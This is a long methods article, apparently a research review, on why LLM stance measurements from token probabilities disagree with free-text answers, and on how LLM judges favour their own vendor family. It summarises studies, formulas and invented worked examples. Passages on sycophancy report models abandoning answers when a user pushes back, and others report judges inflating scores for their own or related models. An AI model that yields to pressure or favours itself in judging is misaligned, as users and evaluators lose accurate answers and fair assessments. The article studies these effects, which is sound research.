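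In the last column, the average shift over the eleven models is only +0.06, but single models moved by as much as 0.74 points, in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 3.00 on the scale, which is exactly neutral, and 2.26 in prose, much closer to conditional rejection. On these 20 scenarios, the models' rankings in the two formats were almost uncorrelated (Spearman's correlation was 0.01), although with eleven models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6. Claude and four other models in the table did not provide log probabilities, so their scale scores come from sampled numbers.

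### What the four studies support together

Researchers can't assume that a model's logit reading matches its text, and a result from one model doesn't carry over to another. Among models given the same questions and instructions, the rate at which answer letters matched the text differed several-fold. All four studies fit this conclusion, although Ahnert and colleagues' work supports it only indirectly, through differences in stability and accuracy.

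There is also good evidence that first-token probabilities from a bare prompt change with example answers, option order and even the space before an option letter. The evidence that free-text answers are steadier is weaker, because refusals and missing options can make them look steadier than they are.

It is unclear whether better models close the gap between logit and free-text readings. In *My Answer is C*, the mismatch was smaller for larger Llama 2 models, probably because they are better at following the instruction to answer with a letter. The letter then better predicts which option the model will write, but that is much easier to predict than the position it takes in a paragraph. In the human-rights study, where the models wrote without answer options, the positions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick still shifted.

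None of the four studies reports the most direct measure, an item-level match rate or kappa between a logit reading and free prose on the model's own stance. None corrects the agreement between formats for the reliability of each reading either, so an observed gap combines real differences between the formats with noise in both. Agreement between methods could be computed from the data Ahnert and colleagues released, but it would describe predictions about people rather than the model's own stance.

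### Later comparisons, and the gap for closed models

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (October 2026) had models rate general statements and compared the rating each model wrote with the average implied by its token probabilities. The two correlated at 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95% to 99% of items, while OLMo did so for as few as 58% on some questions.

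The OLMo figure is odd because the models wrote their ratings at temperature 0 and nearly all the probability was on valid answers. If both readings came from the same position in the same prompt, the written rating would have to be the most probable one. A difference in prompt or position is therefore a more plausible explanation than a gap between what the model writes and what it believes. Both readings are ratings on a fixed scale, so the study's results don't apply to free prose.

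*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares free sentences, yes/no tokens and choices between labels for judgments about stories in several languages. Changing which term the question named altered 27% of the label choices but only 8% of the judgments in free sentences, which supports the view that fixed answers are more sensitive to wording. Free sentences also produced more extreme scores, with 81% at an end of the scale, compared with 57% for labels from a single order and generation. Disagreement between the methods was only weakly related to how unstable the repeated answers were (Spearman correlation 0.25), so random variation alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

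As of October 2026, no published comparison of logit and free-text stances in a frontier closed model has turned up. The closest study of a recent one is *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares GPT-5.2's log probabilities with the probabilities it states in words, but doesn't measure stances or free prose. It estimates the same coefficient from both sources on 30 difficult science questions, and the median is about 0.80 from log probabilities and 1.06 from stated ones.

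Limited access to log probabilities is the main obstacle to comparing logit and free-text readings on closed models, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) also notes. For stances, the best evidence on closed models still comes from the human-rights study, which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old. A researcher could run the comparison today on GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

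## Finding the cause of a disagreement

To find out which of the differences between a logit reading and a free-text reading caused a mismatch, a researcher can put four more readings between the two, so that the method changes in small steps:

1. Logit reading: the prompt lists two options, support and oppose, and she reads their probabilities.
2. Forced choice: the prompt stays the same, but the model writes its answer.
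3. Forced choice with a neutral answer: she adds a third option, "It depends".
4. Forced choice after reasoning: the model writes two or three sentences, then picks one of the three options.
5. Short free text: she removes the options and asks for a reply of two or three sentences, which a judge labels.
6. Long free text: she asks for several paragraphs.

The researcher keeps the statement, system prompt, model version and temperature fixed throughout, so a shift in stance can be traced to the step where it occurs. Only step 5 makes two changes, removing the options and adding the judge. To separate their effects, the researcher can delete the final choice from the step 4 responses and have the judge label the remaining sentences. If the judge's labels nearly always match the options the model picked, the judge is unlikely to have caused a shift at step 5.

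She should also run each reading twice, since a step explains nothing if it moves the stance no further than a plain repeat does. In this invented example, the table gives the most common answer to each of 100 items:

| Reading | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logit reading | 68 | – | 32 |
| 2. Forced choice | 67 | – | 33 |
| 3. With "It depends" | 30 | 58 | 12 |
| 4. After reasoning | 28 | 59 | 13 |
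| 5. Short free text | 31 | 54 | 15 |
| 6. Long free text | 13 | 79 | 8 |

The stance changes at steps 3 and 6. When the model can answer "It depends", it takes a side on only 42 items and supports 30 of them (71%). That is close to the 67% in the forced choice, so the forced choice got the overall direction about right but didn't show how weak the support was. With longer replies, another 25 items become neutral. Items that swap sides can cancel out in the totals, so she should also compare neighbouring readings item by item.

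The effect of a step can depend on the steps before it. For example, reasoning may move the stance only when the model is free to answer "It depends". The researcher can check a suspected cause by undoing only that change after all the changes have been made. If the gap arises because the forced-choice format has no neutral answer, a free-text prompt telling the model to pick a side should bring back the forced-choice stance.

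### From probabilities to a written choice

At a temperature of 1, the software samples the written answers from the same probabilities that the logit reading measures. The two methods should therefore agree apart from sampling error, which largely cancels out over many items.

A larger movement usually indicates one of the measurement problems described earlier: a wrong token position, a missing label variant, a different chat template or low valid mass.

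### Allowing a neutral answer

Röttger and colleagues showed in early 2024 how much a forced choice can hide. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral answer. They gave ten models the propositions and the four options without telling them to pick one.

Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. Llama 2 7B gave one for 6.5% of the propositions, and the most compliant model, Mistral 7B v0.1, gave one for only 75.8%. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95% of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, but only 6% refused to answer. Most (63%) argued for both sides, and 22% argued for one.

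The wording used to force a choice also mattered. Adding "or I will lose my job" made one version of GPT-3.5 comply more often, while the Llama 2 models, which had complied with plain instructions, stopped answering. Neither version of GPT-4 gave more than a few valid answers under any wording. These models are old, but the forcing instruction can still determine which items get a score.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing one. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers. At least one model gave only neutral answers, so every preference it stated in the version without neutral options came from being forced to choose.

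The same study shows that allowing neutral answers can change a measure of agreement. For each model, Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values twice, once from these direct comparisons and once from the actions the model chose in 3,000 dilemmas. With forced choices in both, the two rankings of Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers in the direct comparisons, then excluding them, raised the correlation to about 0.7, probably because forcing a choice between two values the model doesn't clearly rank adds a nearly random result.

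When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few non-neutral answers remained to produce a stable ranking. Both rankings are about values, so the study doesn't compare logits with free text. But it shows that the handling of neutral answers can determine a correlation, much as it can a match rate.

If adding "It depends" moves answers to neutral and the remaining answers split as they did before, the model leans weakly in the direction the forced choice showed. If the split reverses, option-order bias may have determined the forced answers. Adding an option also changes the list, so the researcher should rotate "It depends" through every position before drawing either conclusion.

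### Reasoning before the choice

If the stance changes when the model writes before answering, the researcher should look at the individual samples as well as their mean. If nearly all of them end in the same new answer, this suggests that the model's arguments consistently favour one side. If the samples split between support and opposition, the answer depends on which argument the model happens to write.

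A researcher can test whether the content of the reasoning matters by inserting different texts before the answer and reading the answer-token probabilities after each. The texts could be the model's own reasoning, an argument for the opposite side, and filler of the same length that contains no argument. If the filler has the same effect as the reasoning, the arguments didn't cause the change in probabilities.

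In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) used such replacements to study how 11 recent closed models respond when a user pushes back on an answer. In one experiment on moral questions, they replaced the model's first answer with a bare verdict, a verdict with the model's own rationale, or a verdict with filler about careful thought that contained no argument. Across nine models, the rationale reduced the effect of a fairly confident opposing opinion by only 3.1 percentage points compared with the bare verdict. The filler produced much of the same reduction, so most of the rationale's effect came from its length and form.

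Written work had a clearer effect on arithmetic questions, which have a correct answer. The opposing opinion raised the share of changed answers in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 32 percentage points. Replies in which the model visibly recalculated accounted for 29.7 of these points, and replies without such work accounted for 2.2. When this model recalculated under pushback, it mostly ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without recalculating. The models chose whether to show their work, so this isn't a controlled test of reasoning. Opinion items also have no correct answer, so a change after reasoning could be an improvement or a drift.

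### Removing the options

In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the four options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B express an opinion on each proposition in formats such as a blog post. The prompts still required a clear stance for or against, so the missing neutral answer can't explain the results. Errors by GPT-4, which judged the replies, can't explain them either, because its labels matched the human labels on at least 99% of the 200 replies checked.

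GPT-3.5 gave different positions in the two formats on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, about a third of the total in each case. Every change was from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text, whereas random variation would have produced changes in both directions. The models may have been more likely to choose "agree" when it was a listed option, or more likely to disagree when writing an opinion piece. People labelled 79% of the 200 checked replies as disagreement, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

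This one-way movement also affects the political interpretation. Röttger and colleagues found that most changes on economic propositions moved the models to the right, and most changes on social propositions moved them toward libertarian positions. But a model that simply disagrees more often will move right on a left-wing proposition and left on a right-wing one, so the overall shift depends partly on which side the questionnaire's propositions take. Rewording every proposition to state the opposite would show whether the model had changed its politics or its tendency to disagree.

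A judge can also make a model's stance appear to change when it hasn't. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models on statements from 15 psychological questionnaires that measure authoritarian attitudes. In the closed version, the model chose a point on an agreement scale. In the open version, it reasoned step by step, and its reply counted as authoritarian only if all three judge models rated it that way.

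This rule misses many authoritarian replies. In a check against 200 human labels, it caught 38% of them (the true-positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flagged 3% of the others (the false-positive rate, FPR). Suppose a model's true rate is 30% in both formats. The judges would then flag 0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.03, or 13.5%, of its open replies, and the model would seem to become much less authoritarian in free text. Einwiller and colleagues correct for this with the formula

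$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share the judges flagged and $p$ the estimated true share. In the example, (0.135 − 0.03)/(0.38 − 0.03) gives back 30%.

The corrected figure is sensitive to the error rates. The same 13.5% would imply a true rate of 42% if the judges caught 28% of authoritarian replies, and 23% if they caught 48%. The published intervals are therefore wide. For the Russian model GigaChat, the corrected open rate is 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%. The correction also assumes that the judges make errors at the same rates for every model, which may not hold if some models hedge more than others.

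Einwiller and colleagues then compared both versions with a third test, in which the models wrote texts on political issues in response to realistic requests. Across 14 models, authoritarian rates in these texts correlated at 0.65 with the open answers and at 0.01 with the closed ones. The intervals, 0.02 to 0.91 and −0.47 to 0.61, overlap too much to show that the open version predicts better. A version of Gemma 4 also helped judge both the open answers and the realistic texts, so shared judging errors could have raised the 0.65 correlation. The open version both removed the options and added reasoning, so the study can't separate the effects of these two changes.

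Other studies disagree about whether a model's answers stay consistent across formats. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which questionnaire answers and free-text responses to concrete situations were almost unrelated within the same model, with a median rank correlation of 0.04. It also cites Moore and colleagues, who found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open formats. The first study changed the questions as well as the format, which could account for some of the difference.

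### Multiple choice against short replies in WorldPOLL

WorldPOLL is a set of 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians, half from ruling and half from opposition blocs in 23 countries. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Whose Side Are You On?* to measure how consistently models take a side on the same post. They collected the posts from X, translated them into English where necessary and filtered them for controversial content.

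Each model responded to every post under seven prompts. Five were multiple-choice and asked whether the model was aligned with the post's viewpoint, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it. All five allowed "neutral" and "not sure" as answers. The other two asked the model to write one or two sentences, either as a direct reply to the post or as a comment to go with a quotation of it. Gemma 3 27B then sorted these texts into the same four categories.

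The most detailed comparison covers 2,000 posts and one subject model, Gemma 3 12B. Osman and colleagues kept only the 1,460 posts where at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. On the other 540, small changes in the question made the stance unstable. On the posts they kept, the multiple-choice stance matched the direct reply 59.8% of the time and the quoting comment 55.4% of the time.

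Osman and colleagues also report an agreement of 75.8%, or 1,107 posts, which they attribute to multiple choice and the quoting comment. They have already given 55.4% for that pair, so the higher figure almost certainly compares the two written texts with each other. All three methods agreed on 714 posts. If 75.8% does belong to the two texts, the 1,460 posts divide as follows:

| Which methods gave the same stance | Posts | Share |
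|---|---|---|
| All three | 714 | 48.9% |
| The two written texts only | 393 | 26.9% |
| Multiple choice and direct reply only | 159 | 10.9% |
| Multiple choice and quoting comment only | 95 | 6.5% |
| No two methods | 99 | 6.8% |

In the largest group of mismatched posts, the two written texts agreed with each other but not with the multiple-choice answer. If the model had just been erratic, a written text would have differed from the other two about as often as the multiple-choice answer did. The likelier cause is therefore the answer format, or something that changed along with it.

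Differences between the prompts may explain the disagreement. The multiple-choice prompts tell the model to answer "neutral" if it neither clearly supports nor clearly opposes the viewpoint. The writing prompts tell it to act as a social media bot and express a clear opinion, and the judge counts any text that leans toward the post as support. Mild approval can therefore count as neutral in multiple choice but as support in a written reply. Using the same definition of "neutral" in both formats, and removing the bot role and the demand for a clear opinion, would show how much of the gap remains.

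Two annotators also examined 30 mismatched posts by hand, assessing all three methods on each post for a total of 90 assessments. In 22 of these, the model agreed or disagreed only weakly. In one, a Spanish politician demanded that Spain break its alliances with the United States, starting with NATO. The model's reply expressed sympathy for the concern but warned that leaving could harm the country's security. A rubric needs a rule for whether such a hedged reply counts as opposed or neutral.

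The annotators found that 3 of the 60 judge labels were wrong, or 5%. This excludes the 30 multiple-choice answers, which have no judge label. In a separate check on replies from seven models, the judge was wrong on 4 of 35 direct replies and 7 of 35 quoting comments, about 16% overall. The lower error rate here is surprising, because these posts were chosen for having labels that disagreed, which should make judge errors more common. The judge may have labeled Gemma's replies more accurately than other models' replies. It is itself a Gemma model, so the next section considers vendor bias.

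Even the higher error rate can't account for the whole gap. If judge errors were the only cause, the multiple-choice stance would match the direct reply on about 89% of posts and the quoting comment on about 80%. The actual match rates are 20 to 30 percentage points lower.

The other causes were less common. The model missed the post's main point in ten assessments, cited insufficient information in nine and refused in five. The refusals were all in multiple choice, which is consistent with the writing prompts discouraging refusals. In seven assessments, the model judged a person, country or group instead of the action the post proposed. The annotators drew the 30 posts from the six most common patterns of disagreement, so these counts show which causes occur but not how common they are overall.

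The same study also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the share of neutral multiple-choice answers from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma 3 12B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Gemma, agreement among the five prompts fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but it stayed at about 68% when "neutral" and "not sure" were left out. Here too, the extra disagreement came from neutral answers rather than from switches between support and opposition.

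For their main results on political leanings, Osman and colleagues kept only the posts on which the methods were consistent enough. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, supported 4 and opposed 17 of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party, and supported 42 and opposed 2 of 100 from the opposition. The model had no stable position on the other 79 ruling-party posts and 56 opposition posts, and these results don't show how it would answer those.

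### Longer replies

A longer reply has more room for objections and conditions, so support in two sentences can turn into a balanced answer over five paragraphs. The judge may also give more weight to the opening than to the conclusion. Using the texts she already has, the researcher can cut the long replies after their first two or three sentences and have the judge label both versions. If the openings match the short replies but the full texts don't, the later paragraphs changed the stance. If the openings already differ from the short replies, asking for a longer reply changed how the model began.

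*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) studied answer length by comparing short and long answers from five small open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. For the short answers, the models chose one of two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes food without asking. Nair and Wang used these choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred values such as honesty and privacy. For the long answers, they had the models write 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference and ranked each value by how early its arguments appeared.

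The value preferences measured from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though instruction tuning improved the match somewhat. However, the scoring changed along with the length, from what the model chose in short answers to how it ordered its arguments in long ones. A model could choose honesty whenever it conflicts with privacy but still list privacy first.

Comparing the three long formats isolates the effect of length better because the scoring stays the same. Preferences from 10 and 20 arguments agreed with each other better than either did with those from 5. This suggests that length matters, although shorter lists also mention fewer values and so give noisier estimates. OLMo 7B shows why the same prompt should be sampled more than once. Its preferences varied a lot between samples of the same long prompt, so its weak match with the short answers is only weak evidence about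 the effect of length.

### When the user pushes back

Some disagreements between formats appear only when a user challenges the model. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which a model had already judged an action in a short moral story, then added one line from the user and asked for the verdict again. The model answered in a free reply ending with a fixed verdict line, as a yes or no, or as a lettered choice. For each format, they also ran the same conversation without the user's line, to subtract the changes that happen without pressure.

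One study ranked ten models by how far a line from the user moved their answers. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the rankings from different formats agreed well, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.93. When the user disputed the answer without stating an opinion, the correlations fell to between 0.30 and 0.63. The study ranked how easily the models give way, not their stances, and it used only written answers, with no logit readings. It still shows that two formats can agree well under one kind of prompt and much less under another.

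Part of the reason is that pressure changed the models' preference for "no". As with the preference for "yes" discussed earlier, two opposite questions reveal it, here whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. If a model prefers "no", its "yes" shares for the two questions add up to less than 100%. Without pressure, the bias on the moral stories was at most 6.6 points in either direction. Under a confident opposing opinion, it moved toward "no" by up to 26.4 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A correction for a format's bias that is estimated from plain prompts may therefore not work in a conversation.

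Pressure also had much more effect on stories where the model was undecided. Huang and Zhang measured this from repeated first answers, but a logit reading gives the same kind of information. If $p$ is the probability of support and the only alternative is opposition, then

$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even split. A mild opposing opinion moved answers by about 40 percentage points more when $u$ was at least 0.35 than when all 21 first answers had agreed.

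The same calculation can help at every step of the diagnostic sequence. If the stance changes mainly on items with a high $u$, the model had only a weak preference on those items. A change on items with a $u$ near 0 is stronger evidence that the format caused it. However, $u$ can't separate weak preferences from firm ones in models that put nearly all their probability on one option for every item.

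### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Probable cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The logit reading and the forced choice differ | Wrong token position, a missing label variant or low valid mass | Compare the most likely tokens with the start of the sampled replies |
| A repeat of the same reading moves the stance as much as a change of format | Sampling noise or a weak preference | Add replies and sort the items by $u$ |
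| Many answers become neutral, but the rest split as before | A weak lean that the forced choice exaggerated | Demand a side in free text and see whether the lean returns |
| Many answers become neutral, and the rest change sides | Option-order bias in the forced choice | Rotate the options, including "It depends" |
| Samples end on different sides after reasoning | The answer depends on the arguments the model happens to write | Sample more reasoning, then replace it with filler or opposing arguments |
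| Nearly all changes go from "agree" to "disagree" when the options disappear | A preference for "agree" on the list or a habit of disagreeing in prose | Reverse every statement |
| The judge's label for the reasoning differs from the option the model picked | Judge error, or reasoning that doesn't support the choice | Have people label the same text |
| Two free-text prompts agree with each other but not with multiple choice | Different thresholds for "neutral", or a role or demand in the writing prompt | Use one definition of "neutral" and remove the role and the demand |
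| The stance moves only in long replies | Added qualifications, or a judge that reads long texts differently | Label the opening and the full reply separately |
| The formats disagree only after the user pushes back | A format bias that changes under pressure | Run each format with and without the user's line |

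## When the judge and the subject come from the same vendor

Researchers often use a judge from the same *vendor family* as one of their subjects. A vendor family is the set of models that one company releases, which tend to share training data and post-training methods. In the human-rights study, GPT-4.1 scored paragraphs by GPT-4o, and in WorldPOLL, one Gemma model labelled the replies of another. In the open-ended procedures that Ahnert and colleagues tested, each model classified its own text. Such a judge can distort the comparison between the two readings in three ways.

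A judge may favour text from its own vendor's models, because a language model gives high probability to wording like its own and models from one vendor tend to write alike. A judge that rates quality can therefore score such text too highly. The effect on a stance label is less obvious, because neither support nor opposition counts as higher quality. The judge might still read a familiar reply as more decided than it is, and label it 5 instead of 4.

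The judge may also label an ambiguous reply according to its own position. For example, if a reply gives arguments for and against a congestion charge, a judge that would itself answer "yes" may read the reply as leaning toward yes. Two models with similar training probably favor the same answer, so the label would agree with the subject's logit reading even though the text favors neither side.

The judge may also share the subject's blind spots. Suppose the subject writes that a congestion charge simply makes drivers pay the true cost of the road. Many readers would take that as support, but a judge trained on similar data may treat it as plain economics and label the reply neutral. The judge then misses a stance instead of inventing one, which can lower the agreement with the logit reading.

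### Agreement that comes from the judge's own views

In an invented example, a subject model answers 100 items, and the logit reading is non-neutral on all of them. In free text, 60 replies are clear, and 48 of these match the logit reading. The remaining 40 replies are hedged and count as neutral under the rubric, so none of them match, and the correct agreement is 48%.

Now suppose the judge labels each of the 40 hedged replies with its own position on the item. That position matches the subject's logit reading on 75% of items if the judge and subject come from the same vendor, and on 50% if they don't.

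| Judge | Matches in 60 clear replies | Matches in 40 hedged replies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rubric | 48 | 0 | 48% |
| Uses its own view, same vendor | 48 | 30 | 78% |
| Uses its own view, another vendor | 48 | 20 | 68% |

The 30 extra matches are between the subject's probabilities and a different model's opinions, and don't involve the subject's prose. Switching to an outside judge removes only 10 of them.

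In general, the measured agreement is

$$A = a + h \, g \, m$$

where $a$ is the share of items with a clear reply that matches (0.48), $h$ the share of hedged replies (0.40), $g$ the share of hedged replies that the judge labels by its own view, and $m$ how often that view matches the logit reading. An outside judge lowers $m$, and a better rubric lowers $g$. If a clear rule for hedged replies cuts $g$ from 1 to 0.25, the same-vendor judge gives 55.5%, much closer to the truth than an outside judge without the rule. It therefore makes sense to fix the rubric before replacing the judge. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a benchmark of visual reasoning, tell their judge to credit only what an answer actually asserts and to infer nothing from hedges. A stance rubric can use the same instruction.

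*Mind the Gap: A Deployed Multi-Agent System for Documentation Maintenance* (2026), a different paper from the values study with the same main title, gives a hint of how often judges fill in open cases like this. It had a panel of three outside judges check 1,121 assertions, with a fourth judge from the agent's own family as a probe. The panel's majority called 813 assertions unverifiable, and the same-family judge called only 678 unverifiable. But most of the same-family judge's extra verdicts went against the assertion (164 "incorrect", compared with the panel's 57), so it reached verdicts more often without being more lenient. A majority of three may also reach a verdict less often than a single judge does, whatever the vendor.

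### Why the subject has to stay fixed

Comparing the scores a judge gives its own family with those it gives other models is an unreliable test for vendor bias, because the family may really be better or worse than the others. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this comparison can mislead.

The study used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family gave one answer to each of 194 open-ended prompts, which makes six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family then compared every pair twice, once in each order, giving 48 verdicts per prompt and 9,312 in all.

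No judge rated text it had written itself, so the design measures a preference for relatives. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the pair counted as a tie. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. It has four parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the judge's overall generosity, $b_c$ is the candidate's average strength across judges, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support that this judge gives this candidate. By definition, the $b_c$ sum to zero over the candidates, and the $\gamma_{jc}$ sum to zero over the candidates and over the judges. Each comparison has exactly one winner, so every judge's average support is 0.5 and $a_j$ is zero.

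The obvious test compares what one judge gives its own family $f$ with what it gives the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = b_f + \gamma_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f}(b_c + \gamma_{fc}) = \frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The last step works because the other three strengths must sum to $-b_f$, and the other three extras to $-\gamma_{ff}$. The result still contains $b_f$, so a strong family makes its own judge look biased and a weak one makes its judge look fair. Comparing different judges on the same candidate removes this term:

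$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \gamma_{ff} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f}\gamma_{jf} = \frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

This is the *same-family lift*, the extra support a judge gives a subject from its own family, compared with what other judges give that same subject. The two calculations give very different results:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Own judge's support for the others | Apparent bias | Other judges' support for it | Same-family lift |
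|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Some lifts differ from the printed supports by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The other three judges also preferred Qwen's answers, so more than half of the strong apparent bias of Qwen's judge came from the answers themselves. Yi's judge also favored its own family, since it rated Yi about equal to its rivals while the other judges gave Yi only 0.421. Both families got the same lift from their own judge over the other judges' scores. The apparent bias correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the candidate family, while the lift correlated at −0.24.

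The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues also compared a panel balanced across the four families with one in which a judge shares a family with one of the two candidates. The two panels gave different results in 18.5% of comparisons.

### How firm the lift is

A judge could favour models from its own family because it recognises real merits that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this by regressing each judge's support on whether the judge and candidate came from the same family. The coefficient, on a log-odds scale, was 0.270 before they added controls for candidate strength, length, similarity of style and other features, and 0.301 after. Two people also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed on 266. For the 248 agreed pairs that could be matched to all four judges, adding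 the human verdict to the regression raised the coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382.

Human judgements of quality therefore don't explain the lift, though they are noisy, with a kappa of 0.482 between the two annotators. The models also did poorly, matching the human consensus 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common answer. A judge that can hardly tell which answer is better may let a slight preference for familiar wording decide. Stronger judges might show a smaller lift on the same pairs, but even they could have trouble choosing between hedged replies.

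Some direct evidence supports the familiarity explanation. Judges gave answers from their own family an average log probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for answers from other families. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.50 and 0.25. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient from 0.299 to 0.116 (61%). This percentage can't be read as the share of the lift that familiarity causes, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated. The measure also covers only the first 400 characters of each answer.

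The order of the answers was a larger problem than their origin. Judges chose different winners in the two orders for 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma's judge did so for 78.8%. Random inconsistency alone can't produce such rates, because a judge that independently picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. The position of the answers must have influenced Gemma's judge. Conflicting verdicts count as ties and dilute the lift, which rises to 0.211 among pairs with consistent verdicts. This higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, because keeping only those pairs changes the mix of pairs and judges. A stance judge sees one reply at a time, so it has no such order effect, but noise in its labels can hide a lift in the same way.

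Across 72 versions of the analysis, the lift ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing Qwen as a judge lowered the headline figure to 0.037. A repeat with smaller judges at full numerical precision gave 0.066 overall, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero. The small number of families is the main limit on generalising. When Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels, the p value was 0.038. Four labels have only 24 arrangements, and 1 in 24 is 0.042, so this kind of test can hardly give stronger evidence without more families. The panel also contained no closed models.

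### Estimates against an outside standard

Another way to separate bias from quality is to compare the judge with a reference score for each answer. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as helpfulness and completeness. Three trained people scored each answer too. Leaving out a constant for each criterion, their regression is

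$$\text{judge's score} = \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{error}$$

Each bracket is 1 when its description applies and 0 otherwise. The term $\delta_j$ accounts for a judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. At equal human scores, $\gamma_j$ is the extra score for the judge's own answers, and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the extra score for answers by other models in its family.

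GPT and Claude judges gave models from their own families higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The effects were small in absolute terms, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about 0.02, roughly the size of their bias toward their own answers.

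If the human scores miss a real difference between model families, the regression counts that difference as bias. The human raters' agreement was low after correction for chance (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), partly because nearly all scores were high. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore replaced the human scores with those of judges from other families and got similar results for GPT and Claude. For stance labels, the human reference would be least reliable on hedged replies, where people disagree most.

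An example from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why the reference matters. The paper paired answers by Qwen 2.5 72B with answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen's answers won 54.5% of comparisons when a reference panel of three other models judged, 52.3% when Qwen judged, and 50.0% when Llama judged. Qwen therefore rated itself slightly too low by the panel's standard, though comparing only the Qwen and Llama judges would suggest self-preference.

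Chen and colleagues found the largest excesses over the reference in small models, with 41.7 percentage points in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen compared with 2.1 in the 14-billion one. To test the role of familiarity, they had another model rewrite both sides' answers in a single style, and the excess in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Researchers could rewrite stance replies in the same way before judging them, but they should compare a sample with the originals because rewriting can drop a hedge.

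In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of story elements instead of prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the models preferred their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that put nearly all their ratings on two neighbouring scores reduced this to 0.003.

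That result fits the idea that judges respond to familiar wording, since a selection from a fixed list has none. It doesn't settle the matter, because choosing story elements differs from writing answers in other ways. In a second experiment, describing a selection to the judge as "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the description was true. This is another reason to delete any sentence in which the subject names itself.

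### Checks on recent models

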